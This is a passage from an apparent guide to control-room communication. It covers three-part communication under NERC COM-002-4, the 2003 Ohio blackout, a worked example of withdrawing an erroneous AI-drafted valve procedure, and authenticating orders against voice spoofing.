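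One remedy is a fixed rule for conflicting information. For example, a control room could require its operators to treat their screens as faulty and send someone to the equipment after two outside reports contradict the screens. In Ohio, AEP's call at 15:19 would have triggered this rule. FirstEnergy sent staff to the substation at 15:48, 29 minutes later and only 18 minutes before the blackout began to spread.

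A backup control centre alone might not have helped. Even if FirstEnergy had recognized the failure at 14:14 and begun a transfer, the two hours that EOP-008-2 now allows would have ended at 16:14.

### Three-part communication

In three-part communication, the sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct. NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017) requires this for spoken instructions from one person to another during a grid emergency. The receiver doesn't have to repeat every word, and can ask to hear the instruction again. If the receiver doesn't answer or has misunderstood, the sender must take further action. FERC approved the standard along with requirements for written protocols, training and a yearly assessment of whether staff follow them.

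Under *Communications*, the rules of Snohomish PUD, a utility in Washington state, speakers give their names, use 24-hour time and standard equipment names, and spell out letters with the phonetic alphabet when needed. The utility uses three-part communication for routine instructions as well as emergency ones, so staff don't have to learn it during a crisis.

The rule covers only instructions. Snohomish PUD notes that a discussion of general information or possible options doesn't count, so the rule wouldn't have covered AEP's warnings in 2003. It would probably still be worthwhile for a control room to ask its staff to repeat back any report of a tripped line. Repetition shows that the receiver heard the words correctly, although both people can still be wrong about the plant.

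### Withdrawing a wrong instruction

Suppose the crew has begun the faulty restart procedure from the earlier example, in which the assistant named valve HV-12 instead of HV-21. The supervisor, Anna Reyes, finds the error at 14:10 and calls the field operator, Marek Novak, on the plant radio.

Anna Reyes, the shift supervisor, first stops the work, saying, "Marek Novak, this is Anna Reyes, shift supervisor. Stop the vessel restart. Do not touch any valves." He repeats the order, "This is Marek Novak. Stop the vessel restart. Do not touch any valves," and she confirms, "That is correct."

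She then withdraws the draft procedure: "The assistant's restart draft, Alpha one seven, issued at 13:52, is cancelled. Do not use any part of it. The approved procedure is Oscar Papa two zero four, revision six. Keep the feed shut and wait for my call before step one."

Novak looks at the copy in his folder and says, "Draft Alpha one seven is cancelled. Use Oscar Papa two zero four, revision five. Keep the feed shut and wait for your call." Reyes corrects him, "That is the wrong revision. Use revision six. I am sending a printed copy." He repeats, "Revision six, I will wait for the printed copy," and she confirms, "That is correct. Which steps of the draft have you done?" He says he opened Hotel Victor one two at 14:06.

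Reyes splits the message because people forget long instructions, and stopping the work can't wait for the explanation. She identifies the draft by its number and time of issue because the assistant may have produced several. She also avoids saying "do not open HV-12" because Novak might hear only "open HV-12" if the radio cut out for a moment. Air traffic controllers take a similar precaution, saying "take off" only when they clear an aircraft to take off or cancel that clearance.

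Her last question is as important as the cancellation. HV-12 belongs to the neighbouring vessel, so opening it may have changed that vessel's pressure or flow. Closing it again immediately could block an outlet that the vessel's operator now needs. Reyes should ask that operator about the vessel's state before anyone touches the valve.

### Finding everyone who acted on it

Reyes also has to reach everyone else who received the draft or could be affected by it, including the control-room operator, the neighbouring vessel's operator, any maintenance crew with a permit on either vessel, and the next shift. If the draft affected a bypass or a trip, she should tell the safety engineer too. Whoever looks after the assistant should stop it from giving the same answer again. On a grid, the list also includes the reliability coordinator and any neighbouring operator whose equipment the instruction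 affected.

The document system may record who opened or printed the draft, but it won't show who photographed a page or told others what it said. The shift log, work permits and recorded radio calls can help identify more people. The control system's history shows changes to powered valves, but someone has to walk the line and compare each hand valve with the approved list.

A single announcement isn't enough to withdraw a draft, because everyone who has the draft must hear that it was withdrawn. When one sender instructs several people, Snohomish PUD confirms that at least one receiver got the instruction. That may be acceptable when one crew can do the job for all, but not for a withdrawal. If eight people have the draft and each has an independent 90% chance of hearing the announcement, at least one almost certainly will, but the chance that all eight will is only 0.9⁸, or 43%.

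Reyes should therefore announce the withdrawal once, then call each person by name and tick off those who repeat it back. If someone doesn't answer, she should assume they are still following the draft and send a runner. The feed should stay shut until she has accounted for everyone.

### Should an assistant use these channels?

NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2014), a draft of the standard, defines an operating instruction as "a command by operating personnel". By that definition, an AI assistant can't issue one, in text or in a synthetic voice. But if an operator gives the assistant's suggestion as a command over the radio, it becomes an operating instruction. The recipient can't tell that the wording came from a model, so the operator has to check it before speaking.

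An assistant could reasonably help draft an announcement that staff approve and record before any emergency. During an emergency, a fixed recording is better because staff have already tested it, and it will give the wrong assembly point only if someone chooses the wrong recording. An automatic dialler can play that recording to 50 people at once without a language model. If an assistant had to compose each message, the emergency channel would depend on the system whose failure it is meant to cover.

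Listening to calls is a more promising use of AI. In the 2003 blackout, an assistant listening to FirstEnergy's calls might have listed the reports of trouble from AEP, two power stations and MISO on a single page by 15:36. Nobody in the control room did this. The assistant would need only a one-way copy of the audio. It could mishear a line name, so operators would have to treat its list as a prompt to check. It might also be unavailable in a blackout.

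Synthetic speech also makes it harder to know who is calling. Software can imitate a voice from a short recording, and recordings of operators become public. In Spain's Congreso de los Diputados, one speaker mentioned published audio of conversations at Red Eléctrica's control centres on the day of the blackout. A familiar voice is therefore weak evidence of identity, and so is the displayed number, which a caller can fake.

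A dedicated line offers better evidence, because it connects to only one other control room. On an ordinary telephone, the person who answers can hang up and call back on the number in a printed directory. On a radio, both people can use a printed list of single-use codes. If the list is secret and each code allows only one attempt, a stranger has one chance in 10,000 of guessing a four-digit code. These checks need no computer network, so they still work when the assistant fails.

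Some orders need a stricter check than others. On the invented vessel, anyone may tell the crew to stop work or shut the feed, because a false order would only lose some production. An order to open the feed or bypass the trip needs full authentication, and the bypass also needs its permit. On a grid, a false order to open a breaker can black out customers, so operators should authenticate orders to open breakers as well as orders to close them.
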